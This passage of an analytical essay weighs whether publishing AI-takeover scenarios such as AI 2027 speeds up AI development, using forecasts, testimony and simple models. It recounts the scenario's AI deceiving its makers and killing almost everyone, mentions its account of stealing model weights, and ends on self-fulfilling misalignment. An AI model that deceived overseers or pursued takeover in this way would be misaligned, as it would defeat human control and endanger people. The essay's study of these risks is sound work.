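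In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland gave several reasons for publishing AI 2027. The team thought people often talked about an AI takeover without working out what it would look like, and that nobody had written a realistic account that went all the way to superintelligence. A concrete story would let critics say exactly where they disagreed. Lifland also thought it would reach more people than an abstract argument and make the subject feel more urgent.

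"AI 2027" follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which builds AI mainly to speed up its own research. It measures this speedup with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier leaves out gains from buying more chips. "AI 2027" attributes about half of AI progress to algorithms, so a multiplier of 1.5 makes overall progress only about 25 percent faster.

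OpenBrain's multiplier reaches 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. China steals its best model the next month, which makes the race much closer. The forecast published alongside the story gives a multiplier of 5 for AI that can do the work of the best human programmers, 25 for AI that can do all the work of the best AI researchers, 250 for AI far better than those researchers, and 2,000 for superintelligence. All four milestones fall between March and December 2027 in the story. At a multiplier of 250, a year's worth of progress on algorithms takes about a day and a half.

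Such a pace could not last. In the forecast's example, human researchers in a field would have run out of improvements after five to ten years, and AI with a multiplier of 100 would run out of the same improvements after 18 to 37 days.

By autumn, OpenBrain's staff have evidence that their AI is working against them, and a committee has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending, OpenBrain continues, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, which turns out to work. Lifland said the team wanted to show what success might look like and to avoid seeming too sure of disaster. They also tried to write a good ending that did not depend on solving the problem in a few months, but could not make the international politics believable.

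Lifland said that the team had, roughly, forecast computing power first and then written the story around the results. The forecasts of when AI would automate coding, and how fast it would improve afterwards, came later and mainly explained the team's reasoning. These later forecasts influenced the spacing of some milestones, but moving the whole story to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting.

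The team tried to make the main developments likely but accepted that many details were unlikely. Lifland thought they had put the probability of the AI having the goals described in the story at perhaps 10 or 20 percent. He also explained why a story made only of likely events would be misleading. An extraordinary event with a 3 percent chance of happening each month has about a 52 percent chance of happening at least once in two years.

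### How the dates changed

When *AI 2027* was published, most of its team expected the intelligence explosion to come later than 2027. Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, that Kokotajlo's median date had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were working on the project, though Kokotajlo still considered 2027 the single most likely year. The other members had later medians, some in the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast" scenario, one with about a one-in-five chance of things going at least that fast.

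Their forecasts moved later over the following months. Around the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. An Automated Coder is AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. News reports about the later dates caused some confusion, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) addressed in January in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

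Three months later, the forecast dates moved earlier. Kokotajlo (2026) put his median at mid-2028 and reported Lifland's as mid-2030. Both had relied heavily on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. New models had continued the fast trend, and Kokotajlo now thought that length was doubling every 4 months rather than every 5.5.

He had also thought an Automated Coder would need to succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take a person three years. After seeing what Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could do, he lowered this to one year, which was a matter of judgement. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, this change alone brings the date forward by more than six months.

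The team soon became dissatisfied with this method, because nobody knew what task length would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) introduced an alternative based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI currently doubled their speed, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. On these estimates, an Automated Coder would arrive in the first half of 2028.

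The starting figure is very uncertain. Anthropic employees had reported an average speed-up of 4 times, while a METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR believed its result was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. If the true figure was 1.04, the same calculation gives about 45 months instead of 21.

The team also compared real events with the story and estimated that AI was progressing at about 70 to 90 percent of the story's pace. At 75 percent, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Some predictions had failed, including one that a Chinese national effort would bring the country's AI companies together by mid-2026. The team changed its model to include the time needed to retrain AI systems, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a general reason to expect this effect.

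The team clarified that its dates now assume AI develops as fast as technically feasible, without governments slowing it down. Quoting a date without that condition makes the forecast sound more definite than it is. Kokotajlo's median had moved by more than a year within about three months, so a government that planned around any one of these dates could easily be too early or too late.

### What a developer could use

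*AI 2027* comes closer than the other forecasts to giving usable technical information. Its section on the theft of OpenBrain's model describes how spies with an insider's help might get the files out of a data centre unnoticed. These details would be more useful for stealing a model than for building one, and security staff at AI companies could use them to look for weaknesses.

The story also attributes OpenBrain's March 2027 breakthroughs to two ideas. One is to let a model carry its thoughts forward as long lists of numbers, which hold much more information than written words. The other is to use a lot of computing power to get the best possible answers from a model, train a new version to produce similar answers quickly, and repeat. Researchers had already published both ideas, and the story gives no code or settings that would make either work.

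But it does show readers which published ideas a well-informed group, led by a former OpenAI employee, considered promising. For this reason, Conjecture's 2022 policy was to presume that disclosing its own interest in a known technique was hazardous. The harm from naming these two techniques depends on how many of the developers who could use them were already trying to.

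## The argument that the attention cost had already been paid

People have often defended writing about recursive self-improvement by arguing that the idea is already familiar. A warning has an attention cost, which is the harm it does by leading more people, funders or governments to pursue what it warns about. But if everyone who might race to build self-improving AI heard of the idea years ago, perhaps most of that harm has already happened, and one more essay adds hardly any.

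This defence usually takes up a sentence or two in a discussion of something else. Written out in full, it goes like this:

1. The people able to race towards an intelligence explosion already know the idea.
2. One more publication therefore adds little to their motivation.
3. Other people do not yet know the idea, and could use it to reduce the danger.
4. Publishing therefore does more good than harm.

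The argument depends as much on the claim about people outside the AI industry as on the claims about racers. If those people could do nothing useful with the idea, publishing it would be nearly harmless, but there would be almost no reason to do it.

### Versions from 2020 to 2025

In July 2020, soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3, Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher in London, published *Are We in an AI Overhang?* He defined an overhang as a period when people can already build transformative AI but haven't, "because no-one's realised it's possible", and worried that the world was in one. He thought GPT-3 would prompt companies such as Google and Facebook to start projects 100 times as large within months. He also touched on recursive self-improvement, and expected the world economy to double in about four years if a thousandfold increase in scale produced something that could design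 better algorithms and hardware.

A LessWrong moderator wanted to add the post to the site's curated list, which would bring it more readers, but worried that it might encourage companies to scale up without concern for safety. After talking to some other people, the moderator curated it anyway. When a reader asked why, the moderator answered that the view was already "reasonably frequent among people in ML" (machine learning), so slightly reducing the number of believers would not make much difference, while a good account of the arguments could help people coordinate. The moderator also expected the next post on the subject to contain less about safety than this one. The post had already found readers on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, so the moderator thought curating it would add little to any harm it did.

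By 2023, people were applying the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement. In a LessWrong discussion after the release of GPT-4, one commenter described a company that builds an artificial AI researcher as good as its own technical staff, makes many varied copies, and has them work on the next generation. The commenter did not consider describing this much of a hazard because many people had already thought and written about it. In *Where's the foom?*, also from 2023, someone replied that people racing ahead could think up mechanisms better than politicians could.

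Another version of the argument was that someone else would soon have the same idea. Someone preparing an entry for an Open Philanthropy essay contest wanted to explain why more ambitious tasks require more "agentic" AI, meaning AI that pursues goals over many steps. A clear explanation might persuade developers to build such AI, but the writer reasoned that any experiment plausible enough to attract a developer would probably occur to someone else within a couple of months. A commenter went further and advised the writer to think of obvious things to try, then look at the AI papers published six months later, where somebody would have tried them all.

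Kokotajlo gave the best-known version of the argument in 2025, when Sun asked him in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* whether *AI 2027* might help bring about what it predicted. One of the two routes she had in mind was that future AI systems might read the story during training and learn to behave like the AI in it. Kokotajlo found this rather silly as an objection. He compared such a system to a moon rocket with raccoons living in the machinery, and said that the builders should take out the raccoons but the astronauts still should not get on.

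He took the other route, through people, much more seriously. He worried that AI companies would use *AI 2027* in their pitches to investors and spend the money on going faster. They might also cite it to justify cutting corners on safety, by pointing to China or a less careful competitor. But he thought the companies would be rationalising what they already wanted to do, and would find another excuse without *AI 2027*. He did not think it made much difference to their fundraising or their behaviour.

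Kokotajlo also said that the benefits were "incredibly worth it", because people needed to know where the world was heading. He compared keeping quiet to telling everyone on a bus that it was about to go off a cliff, but that they must not talk about it in case the driver accelerated. He thought the best hope was to get the driver to brake, but admitted that the worry "does keep me up at night a bit".

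### What potential racers already knew

There is good evidence that developers at the leading companies were familiar with the idea. Kokotajlo told Sun it was an "open secret" that a great many of them expected something roughly like *AI 2027* but were too busy making it happen to write about it. As a former OpenAI employee, he was well placed to know, although the claim also made his own scenario look less harmful. The company researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed later that year said they regularly discussed recursive improvement at work.

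In 2026, about 1,337 people signed a statement that the leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". The signatories included chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to Clark in *Import AI 467* (2026). The statement came too late to show what they believed before *AI 2027*, and some may have formed their views partly by reading published forecasts. But engineers who already use AI to write training code can see for themselves that AI could help build its successor.

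Knowing the idea could mean having heard of it, expecting it to happen soon, or being ready to spend a billion dollars on it. The discussion of Jones's post mixed these up. Jones feared that nobody had realised what was possible, while the moderator thought the post was fairly safe because plenty of researchers shared its view. Both could have been roughly right if researchers believed that much larger models would work and the executives who controlled their budgets did not. In that case, the post could still have done harm by reaching the executives, even though many researchers already agreed with it.

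Engineers are also not the only people who can join the race. They need chips, electricity and a great deal of money, so an investor who decides to pay for these joins too, as does a government that starts its own programme or relaxes its rules to help a national company. Workplace conversations among company researchers are poor evidence about investors and governments.

A writer can also move from a familiar idea to a less familiar one. The 2023 commenter who thought the automated-researcher scenario was safe to discuss went on to suggest where the easiest gains might lie. One was that automated researchers could share work far better than people can. Another was a way to speed up certain calculations that, according to the commenter, was not yet mainstream and appeared mostly in "rather obscure papers". Every serious developer may have read those papers, but the defence that many people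 had written about the general scenario did not cover them.

### Why a known idea can still do harm

An attention hazard can, by definition, come from an idea that people already know, so showing that they know it does not rule the hazard out. Bostrom suggested that the amount of "buzz" around an idea is one sign of how much potential it still has. He also described an "evocation hazard", in which the way someone presents information triggers psychological processes that a dry account of the same facts would not.

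The idea that AI might improve itself was old, but *AI 2027* told it as a story with months, company names and a race against China, which could make it feel urgent to someone who had heard it before and not been concerned. The team had Scott Alexander rewrite the forecast to be more engaging because they expected the writing to matter, and it surely did. They could not limit its effect to readers who would respond by being careful.

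Tamsin Leake, a co-founder of the alignment theory group Orthogonal, argued in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* (2024) that being "already out there" is a matter of degree. If a ship has 85 percent sailed, Leake did not want anyone to bring it up to 87. Hardly anybody gives every known idea the attention that would best serve their goals, so a reminder can change what they work on. Calling an idea frightening does not help much, because readers still learn that the idea is powerful.

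Leake wanted people to share nearly all their ideas about AI only in private conversations between trusted alignment researchers. A new idea, Leake argued, would usually help the people trying to build superintelligence more than those trying to make it safe, because the first group was larger and had far more money. Leake conceded that no system for sharing research privately existed, and wanted people to keep their ideas to themselves until one did. Leake suggested that anyone who found this too difficult could stop thinking about AI and play a computer game. The rule had an exception for writing that helps people reason better or helps developers realise that their safety plans will fail, so it would still allow some warnings.

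Several researchers replied that Leake overestimated how easily an idea spreads. One said it is hard to come up with something that helps capabilities a lot. Researchers see far more ideas than they can try, so they usually ignore an idea unless there is strong evidence that it works or a highly respected researcher endorses it. Another pointed out that people outside the leading companies often cannot tell where the frontier is, so they think their ideas are newer than they are. If they are too frightened to test an idea, they may keep believing it is dangerous when it would not have worked.

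These are good reasons to worry less about an unknown person's untested technical idea. They are less reassuring about a forecast by well-known people, because endorsement by someone credible was one of the two things that made researchers pay attention. Investors may also find the claim that AI will soon be enormously powerful more convincing from a critic of the industry than from a company that wants money. In an exchange in *se gyges response to ai 2027*, one participant defended the team's motives by pointing out that it had said in a footnote that it was "emphatically" not trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, and that Kokotajlo had left OpenAI over safety. Both facts are evidence that he meant to warn people, but this defence misses that his departure also makes him a more persuasive source for anyone raising money to cite.

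Kokotajlo's claim about excuses therefore holds better for some audiences than for others. If a company's leaders have already decided to automate AI research, taking away one excuse is unlikely to stop them. But they may need the excuse to persuade an undecided investor, board member or regulator, and sometimes only a better excuse will do that.

In *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, a blog post from the weeks after the scenario came out, the AI Futures Project answered the concern about investors by writing that AI companies already had them "beating at their doors". Its example was Safe Superintelligence, which was valued at $30 billion without ever having made a product. This supports the claim that one more story would not change much, especially if extra enthusiasm has diminishing returns, as Christiano argued. But a company with no product can only be worth $30 billion because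 of what investors expect it to do. So the example is also evidence that expectations about future AI, which forecasts are meant to change, can move a great deal of money.

### Ideas that someone else would soon have

If somebody else would have had an idea in three months, publishing it today brings it forward by at most three months. That limits the harm, but it similarly limits the benefit when others would soon have published the same warning. Arguing that others would publish anyway therefore also weakens the case for publishing.

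One alignment researcher on a forum drew the opposite conclusion from the same premise. If he has an idea that would be important if true and that anyone building AGI would eventually have to discover, he does not publish it. He can think about it privately until somebody else publishes it, and then discuss it freely. He therefore loses little by waiting, and developers do not get the idea early from him. He decides case by case, which he finds "super annoying and stressful", and does not expect ever to know whether he has chosen correctly.

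His approach suits a technical idea better than a public warning, because a safety researcher can use an unpublished idea in private, but a government cannot prepare for something nobody has explained to it. If officials need several years to write and enforce rules, waiting three months for someone else to publish a warning leaves them three months less to prepare. That person's warning may also be worse, as the moderator feared in 2020.

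It is also unclear how quickly other people have the same ideas. One participant in the discussion about the essay contest had kept some potentially hazardous ideas private for perhaps ten years, and thought safety researchers might consider a wider range of ways to build AI than developers did. If so, developers would not have tried everything within six months. Nobody can check this without seeing the ideas, and people often think more highly of their private ideas than others would.

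### How small additions accumulate

Even if earlier publications did nearly all the harm, that alone doesn't determine how much the next one will do. Anyone publishing another scenario has to estimate its marginal effect, which could be tiny if few potential racers remain to persuade, or large if the scenario reaches a new group.

Suppose each publication convinces only 2 percent of the people in some group who still doubt that an intelligence explosion is possible. Each author can then truthfully say that one more publication changes very little. But after fifty publications, only 0.98^50, or about 36 percent, of the original doubters remain, so the fifty together have convinced about 64 percent.

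Each publication also becomes evidence for the next author that the idea is already out. The moderator in 2020 could point to readers on Hacker News, and the commenter in 2023 could point to the many people who had written about automated researchers. Anyone who published a scenario after April 2025 could point to *AI 2027*, whose website had almost a million visitors within weeks. The idea may indeed have been out already each time an author said so. But if authors treat their own contribution as zero, the idea can keep spreading without anyone taking responsibility for it.

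Leake argued that someone pushing in the wrong direction should stop, however small the push. A commenter replied that if the acceptable amount of harm is zero, "you wont be allowed to do anything". The reply is fair, because an author who counts tiny contributions to a race must also count tiny contributions to public understanding, which accumulate too. Fifty publications that together convince most investors could also convince most legislators. Leake's argument is a reason for authors to count the small harm they do, but it doesn't establish that the harm outweighs the benefits.

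The concern about drawing attention also has less force when nearly everyone in a group is already convinced. If 95 percent of developers already expect an intelligence explosion, future publications can convince at most the remaining 5 percent, though they might still make the convinced developers act sooner.

### Who is left to persuade

The number of people a new text persuades depends on its audience. Suppose a text reaches 1,000 developers and 10,000 investors and officials, and that 95 percent of the developers but only 10 percent of the investors and officials are already convinced that an intelligence explosion is a serious possibility. If the text persuades a fifth of the unconvinced people in each group, it persuades 10 developers and 1,800 investors and officials.

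| Audience | People reached | Already convinced | Unconvinced | Persuaded by the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 10 |
| Investors and officials | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 1,800 |

More than 99 percent of the people the text persuades are investors or officials. Its effect on developers is almost harmless, but whether it does more good than harm overall depends on what the 1,800 investors and officials do next.

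Readers who are persuaded won't all act the same way. Suppose a tenth of that audience are investors and the rest are officials, so the text persuades 180 investors and 1,620 officials. Suppose also that every investor puts money into faster AI and every official works for stronger safeguards. If an investor and an official have equal influence, publishing clearly helps. But investors can act quickly, and if each one speeds AI up by as much as ten officials can slow it down, the text does harm, because it adds 1,800 units of acceleration and 1,620 of caution. The two sides balance when an investor has nine times as much influence as an official. Some officials would also want their country to win the race, which would lower this break-even ratio.

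The example shows a flaw in how the argument divides people. It assumes that those who can race already know about the intelligence explosion, and that those who don't know would use the knowledge to reduce the danger. But many investors and governments have not yet taken the idea seriously and could race once they do.

Leake tentatively thought that people and states who hear that AI is powerful and decide to build it do more damage than those who are frightened by it can prevent. A single strong builder could be enough to kill everyone, so preventing this would require stopping every such builder. If that is right, comparing the sizes of the two groups is misleading, because a few builders can outweigh a very large number of cautious people.

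Leake also suggested that if nobody tells the public how powerful AI is, the knowledge will mostly stay with people who worked it out for themselves, and that these people are more likely to be sensible about it. This is less convincing, because many of the people who thought hardest about powerful AI went on to build it, as Kokotajlo's remark about company staff suggests. If nobody told the public, voters and legislators would lack both the knowledge and the computing power that those people have.

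Leake is right, though, that a few powerful builders can do more than many worried outsiders. But a few builders might also be easier for a government to find and regulate than thousands of small ones. How much the number of builders matters therefore depends partly on whether governments act, and governments are unlikely to act against a danger they have not heard of.

### What newly persuaded people could do

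The statement by AI company staff is some evidence that knowing about an intelligence explosion does not always make people want to race. The signatories feared that AI progress could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They also said competition puts every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

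That pressure helps the case for telling officials, because people who already understand the danger may be unable to act on it without officials' help. It also makes the bus comparison a little too simple, because several buses are racing one another and a driver who brakes may expect the others to carry on. Some drivers may also think the road continues and that the first to arrive will win a prize. Shouting about the cliff could persuade them all to stop, but only if they believe in the cliff and trust one another to brake.

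Officials would also need to know which part of the problem matters. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), Max Harms praised the scenario for concentrating on recursive self-improvement. He thought people were distracted by questions such as whether AI tells better jokes than a human, which had nothing to do with the danger of rapidly increasing AI power. He had told lots of people to read the scenario. If he was right, a reader could know a great deal about AI and still learn something important from it.

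But readers who knew about the danger still needed a plan for avoiding it. Harms thought the story's hopeful ending contained "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". A reader who agreed with him would find a vivid account of a race with China and very little usable advice on how to prevent one. Kokotajlo told Sun in 2025 that his team was working on recommendations, but until then he was mostly hoping that people who thought about the dangers would steer away from them.

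His team published the recommendations in July 2026 as *Plan A*, a year-by-year account of what America could do if it made only good decisions. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander explained that the central proposal is a joint regulatory system with China that neither country could easily cheat. The two governments would control the supply of new AI chips and move existing ones to data centres that both could inspect. The team estimates that the governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a country secretly using the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The companies would then raise their models' capabilities together until AI reached the level of the best human minds, and pause for about ten years to work on alignment.

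The plan gives a newly persuaded official something to do other than race. It does not show that officials would follow it, because the team assumed America would act wisely, though it tried to make other countries behave realistically. Alexander said Kokotajlo meant it as a minimum standard, and that voters should ask whether a politician's own proposal leads to an outcome as good. If it works that way, the plan would improve the balance of benefits and harms without making the idea less dangerous when it reaches people who want to race. More of the 1,800 people in the example might respond with caution, but the number persuaded would stay the same.

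### Publishing despite a real cost

Kokotajlo's remarks to Sun contain two different defences of publishing *AI 2027*. One is that companies would behave the same way without it, and if so, publishing it did little harm. The other is that the benefits outweigh the harm, which may be substantial. His sleeplessness makes more sense on the second view, since he would have little reason to lose sleep if he believed all the harm had already happened.

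The bus comparison also belongs with the claim about benefits, because the bus is already heading for the cliff when someone speaks. How bad things will be without a warning matters a great deal here. Suppose silence leaves a 50 percent chance of catastrophe. Publishing has a 10 percent chance of persuading governments to act, which would halve the risk to 25 percent. If they do not act, the extra attention raises the risk by two percentage points to 52 percent. The overall risk after publishing is

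0.1 × 25 + 0.9 × 52 = 49.3 percent,

which is slightly better than silence. If the original risk was only 10 percent and everything else stayed the same, it would be

0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.3 percent,

which is worse. Someone who expects disaster therefore has more reason to accept the cost of a warning than someone who thinks things are going fairly well.

Leake, however, was very pessimistic and still favoured silence, largely because a successful response seemed so unlikely. If the chance that governments act is 1 percent instead of 10, publishing raises the risk from 50 percent to about 51.7. Kokotajlo and Leake could agree about how dangerous AI is and how much attention speeds it up, and still disagree about publishing because they expect different things from governments.

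Some people defend speaking out mainly on grounds of honesty. On this view, a researcher who expects AI to kill millions of people should not tell an official that the main worry is job losses, even if the truth might make the official more interested in AI. The duty holds even if the attention does a lot of harm, and regardless of who already knows. Soares urged people in 2025 to say plainly what they believed. He thought that doing so would also work better, but someone can accept his advice without accepting that prediction.

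But many authors have published more than honesty requires. Honesty can require a researcher to give a truthful answer about when AI might automate its own development, and to correct a false impression left by earlier work. Kokotajlo did this when he told readers of his 2021 story what he had really expected to happen after 2026. Honesty does not require anyone to reveal a training method, name the most promising techniques or have a professional writer make the story more exciting. An author who does those things needs to show that the benefits justify whatever attention this attracts.

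## What is known about the effects of publishing

Nobody has measured how much warnings about AI have sped up its development. Most of the evidence is testimony from founders, officials and critics about their own motives or other people's. One controlled experiment examined what AI models learn from such writing, but not what people do after reading it. The most direct testimony is about essays Yudkowsky wrote long before *AI 2027*.

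### The founding of DeepMind and OpenAI

On 3 February 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that in his opinion Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in AGI, helped DeepMind (now part of Google) to raise money when hardly anyone respectable would discuss AGI, and been "critical in the decision to start openai". Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023) reproduced the post.

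Altman co-founded OpenAI, so he was well placed to know why it began. Two months before Altman's post, Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as he could remember, they had never met. If so, he must have influenced Altman through his writing or through other people, which makes the post unusually direct evidence about the effects of publishing.

Altman was also talking about an opponent who wanted companies like OpenAI to stop. Saying that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to bring AGI closer was an effective taunt, whether or not it was true. Taken literally, the claim means that Yudkowsky, an essayist, contributed more than any of the people who invented the methods OpenAI uses. Altman's narrower claim about OpenAI's founding is more credible, but he made it more than seven years after the event and did not say what the founders would have done without Yudkowsky's influence.

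The DeepMind story has more support. According to DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of a New York Times profile, Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to the venture capitalist Peter Thiel in 2010. Thiel became the company's first major investor, and Google bought it in 2014. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* credits Yudkowsky only with a role in the introduction. The two accounts may well come from the same people, so they may not be independent.

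However, Yudkowsky influenced DeepMind by introducing its founders to Thiel, not by publishing. They were already trying to build advanced AI when they met Thiel, so Yudkowsky affected their funding but did not give them the idea. If another investor would have funded the company within six months, the introduction sped DeepMind up by six months at most. If nobody else would have funded it, the company might have failed, and its researchers might have done similar work at Google or in universities.

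Salon (2024) made a related charge against Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind who later signed an open letter warning of a dangerous race. It accused him of helping to start and fuel that race. Here too, the alleged harm came from investing rather than writing. Tallinn has said that his fund joined only in later rounds and ended up with about 1 percent of the company.

Anthropic is a better example of how worry about AI can lead to another competitor. Its founders left OpenAI partly because they took the possibility of catastrophe more seriously than its other executives did, and their company became one of OpenAI's main rivals. But they were already developing frontier AI at OpenAI, and might have built much the same systems if they had stayed.

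It is also hard to say which part of Yudkowsky's message inspired people to build AI. As a young man he was enchanted by the singularity and wanted to build AGI. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who met the teenage Yudkowsky, recalled that he seemed to think he was the only person clever enough to do it. Yudkowsky came to think only later that making such a system friendly would be extremely difficult. A reader of his early work could therefore have picked up the ambition along with the warning, much as Karnofsky feared the friend in his story would. We cannot tell from the founding histories what effect the warning would have had without the ambition.

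DeepMind's results also drew companies in, alongside his writing. PC Gamer reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman* that Microsoft had tracked DeepMind because of its breakthroughs. Impressive results can start a race even among people who have never read an essay about superintelligence. The two causes are not completely separate, though, because DeepMind may have needed Thiel's money to produce the results.

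Yudkowsky's influence at OpenAI also encouraged caution. The Decoder, summarising a Wall Street Journal report based on a forthcoming book, described a dinner shortly before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Thiel, complaining about employees who worried about safety, told Altman that Yudkowsky had "programmed half the people in your company" to believe in "that stuff". The remark is third-hand and surely exaggerated, but if it is even roughly right, the writing that helped to start OpenAI also gave it staff who wanted to restrain it. Yudkowsky's readers may also have made the leading laboratories more careful than the companies that would otherwise have led the field. Any estimate of the harm done by his essays would have to subtract this benefit, the size of which is unknown.

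These histories are fairly good evidence that safety writing can lead a reader to work on building AI, but poor evidence about how much sooner AGI will arrive as a result, because they contain no estimate of what would have happened without that writing.

They also describe a time when few people took AGI seriously, so persuading one more person could matter a great deal. In an interview reported by Fortune (2025), Altman said that working on AGI in OpenAI's early days was "cancelable", meaning that it could ruin a career, and that it was impossible to overstate how far outside the mainstream AGI was in 2014. By 2025 few developers still needed persuading, though many investors and governments did.

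### The readers of *AI 2027*

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, estimated that the scenario had about a million visitors in its first few weeks. Video versions, including one made by 80,000 Hours, also had millions of views. This is a very large audience for a forecast with research supplements on computing power and security. But the visitor count includes people who closed the page after a minute, and it doesn't show how many visitors controlled budgets or wrote laws.

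Vice President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, and Axios' *First look* mentioned this again in July 2026. Two years before *AI 2027*, Yudkowsky's magazine article calling for a halt to AI development had come up at a White House press briefing, as TIME (2023) noted. Both texts reached people close to the president, but neither reaction was a decision to act. Axios also described the Trump administration in 2026 as having only just come around to the idea of AI safety, but it did not credit *AI 2027*, and by then officials could also see much more capable models. There is even less evidence about investors. Kokotajlo worried that companies would put the scenario in their pitches, but this was a prediction, and he gave no example of a company that had done it.

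SE Gyges, who wrote a point-by-point criticism of the scenario, argued that readers broadly took it as a warning about competition with China rather than about unsafe AI development. In the story, the Chinese AI is never aligned and the American AI might be, so keeping America ahead and keeping AI safe look like the same goal. Gyges thought the techno-thriller material about the arms race distracted readers from the rest, possibly because of Alexander's rewriting.

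Gyges's main evidence was Vance's answer when Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too, and Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Gyges concluded that if the authors had wanted the White House to take a pause seriously, they had completely failed.

A reply on LessWrong called this uncharitable. The commenter argued that Vance would probably have brought up China anyway, because American policymakers had been preoccupied with it for more than a decade and tended to treat any new technology as a way to beat it. The commenter was surprised that Vance did not dismiss the idea of a pause. Zvi Mowshowitz was also pleased, and wrote in *AI #117* that Vance was "actually thinking about it for real".

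The two sides disagree about what Vance would have said if he had never read the scenario. In February 2025, two months before it came out, he told an international summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. In a long interview that May, he sounded more worried. This slightly favors the more hopeful reading, but he had three months of other conversations in between, and a speech to foreign governments calls for a different tone from an interview.

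Vance and everyone else had also already heard plenty about AGI. Another Fortune article (2025) reported that in January 2025 Altman said he was confident OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and that the world might see superintelligence "in a few thousand days". The AI Futures Project noted in the scenario's introduction that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. A jump in investment after April 2025 could easily have come from these claims rather than from the scenario. But *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025), published days before the scenario, reported that many researchers regarded such talk as marketing. Kokotajlo, who had given up equity so that he could criticise OpenAI freely, was harder to dismiss in that way.

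### Forecasts that might fulfil themselves

The AI researchers Jessica Dai and Saffron Huang argued that *AI 2027* obscures how much influence people still have and uses its authors' credentials to make doom seem inevitable, according to Jasmine Sun's introduction to *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*. The machine learning researcher Ben Recht agreed. He thought such forecasts mix evidence with advocacy because forecasters always frame them to advance their own goals.

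A belief that a race is inevitable can help to cause one. Suppose two governments would both like to slow down together, but neither wants to slow down alone. Each values a joint slowdown at 3, racing while the other slows down at 2, a race between both at 1, and slowing down while the other races at 0. If p is the probability that the other government will slow down, the expected values are

slowing down = 3p

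racing = 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p.

Slowing down is the better choice for each government when p, the chance that the other will slow down, is above one half. If each government puts that chance at 60 percent, both slow down, because the expected payoff is 1.8 for slowing down and 1.6 for racing. If a convincing forecast that a race is unavoidable lowers their estimates to 40 percent, both race, because the expected payoffs are then 1.2 for slowing down and 1.4 for racing. The forecast has then caused the race it predicted, which neither government wanted, and its author appears to have shown great foresight.

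This argument holds only if the governments would have been willing to slow down together. If racing while the other side slows down were worth 4 instead of 2, each government would race whatever it expected the other to do, and the forecast would make no difference. Gyges's worry about China is most serious if an agreement was achievable, because *AI 2027* could have done little damage to one that was never possible.

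The AI Futures Project wrote that the scenario was "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that its goal was to predict accurately. In a footnote it added that it hoped the events would not happen. There is no good reason to doubt this, but even a perfectly accurate forecast can affect a government in ways its authors did not intend.

Kokotajlo accepted part of the criticism when Sun put it to him. He said the story was extremely unlikely to happen exactly as written, and that readers sometimes thought the team was more confident than it was, though most did not. He wanted other people to write alternatives, because he thought readers who saw many possible futures would be less likely to mistake one for the truth. The team held a contest to encourage this, but it drew only about 15 entries, mostly of very low quality, so the team's own two endings remained the most detailed versions in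 circulation.

Those endings are a partial answer to Dai and Huang, because which one happens depends on a decision that could go either way. But a committee of ten company executives and officials makes that decision, and everyone else in the story has very little say in it. Dai and Huang could reasonably reply that this is how a scenario hides the influence of voters, workers and legislators, who could act years before any such committee met.

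The team's later work only partly removes this impression. Its 2026 plan recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040, so the team clearly does not consider a fast race unavoidable. According to Axios, however, its members still think people can only delay superintelligence, not prevent it. Company leaders encourage a similar belief for different reasons. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) criticised many of AI's leading proponents for treating superintelligence as inevitable, and quoted Altman as its example. Readers who felt helpless after reading *AI 2027* may therefore have already felt that way.

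### What AI models learn from stories about AI

Another worry is that developers will train future AI systems on these scenarios. Developers first train a language model to predict large amounts of text (pretraining), then train it to behave as an assistant (post-training). If the pretraining text contains many examples of AI systems deceiving their makers, a model told that it is an AI assistant may predict that it should do the same. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

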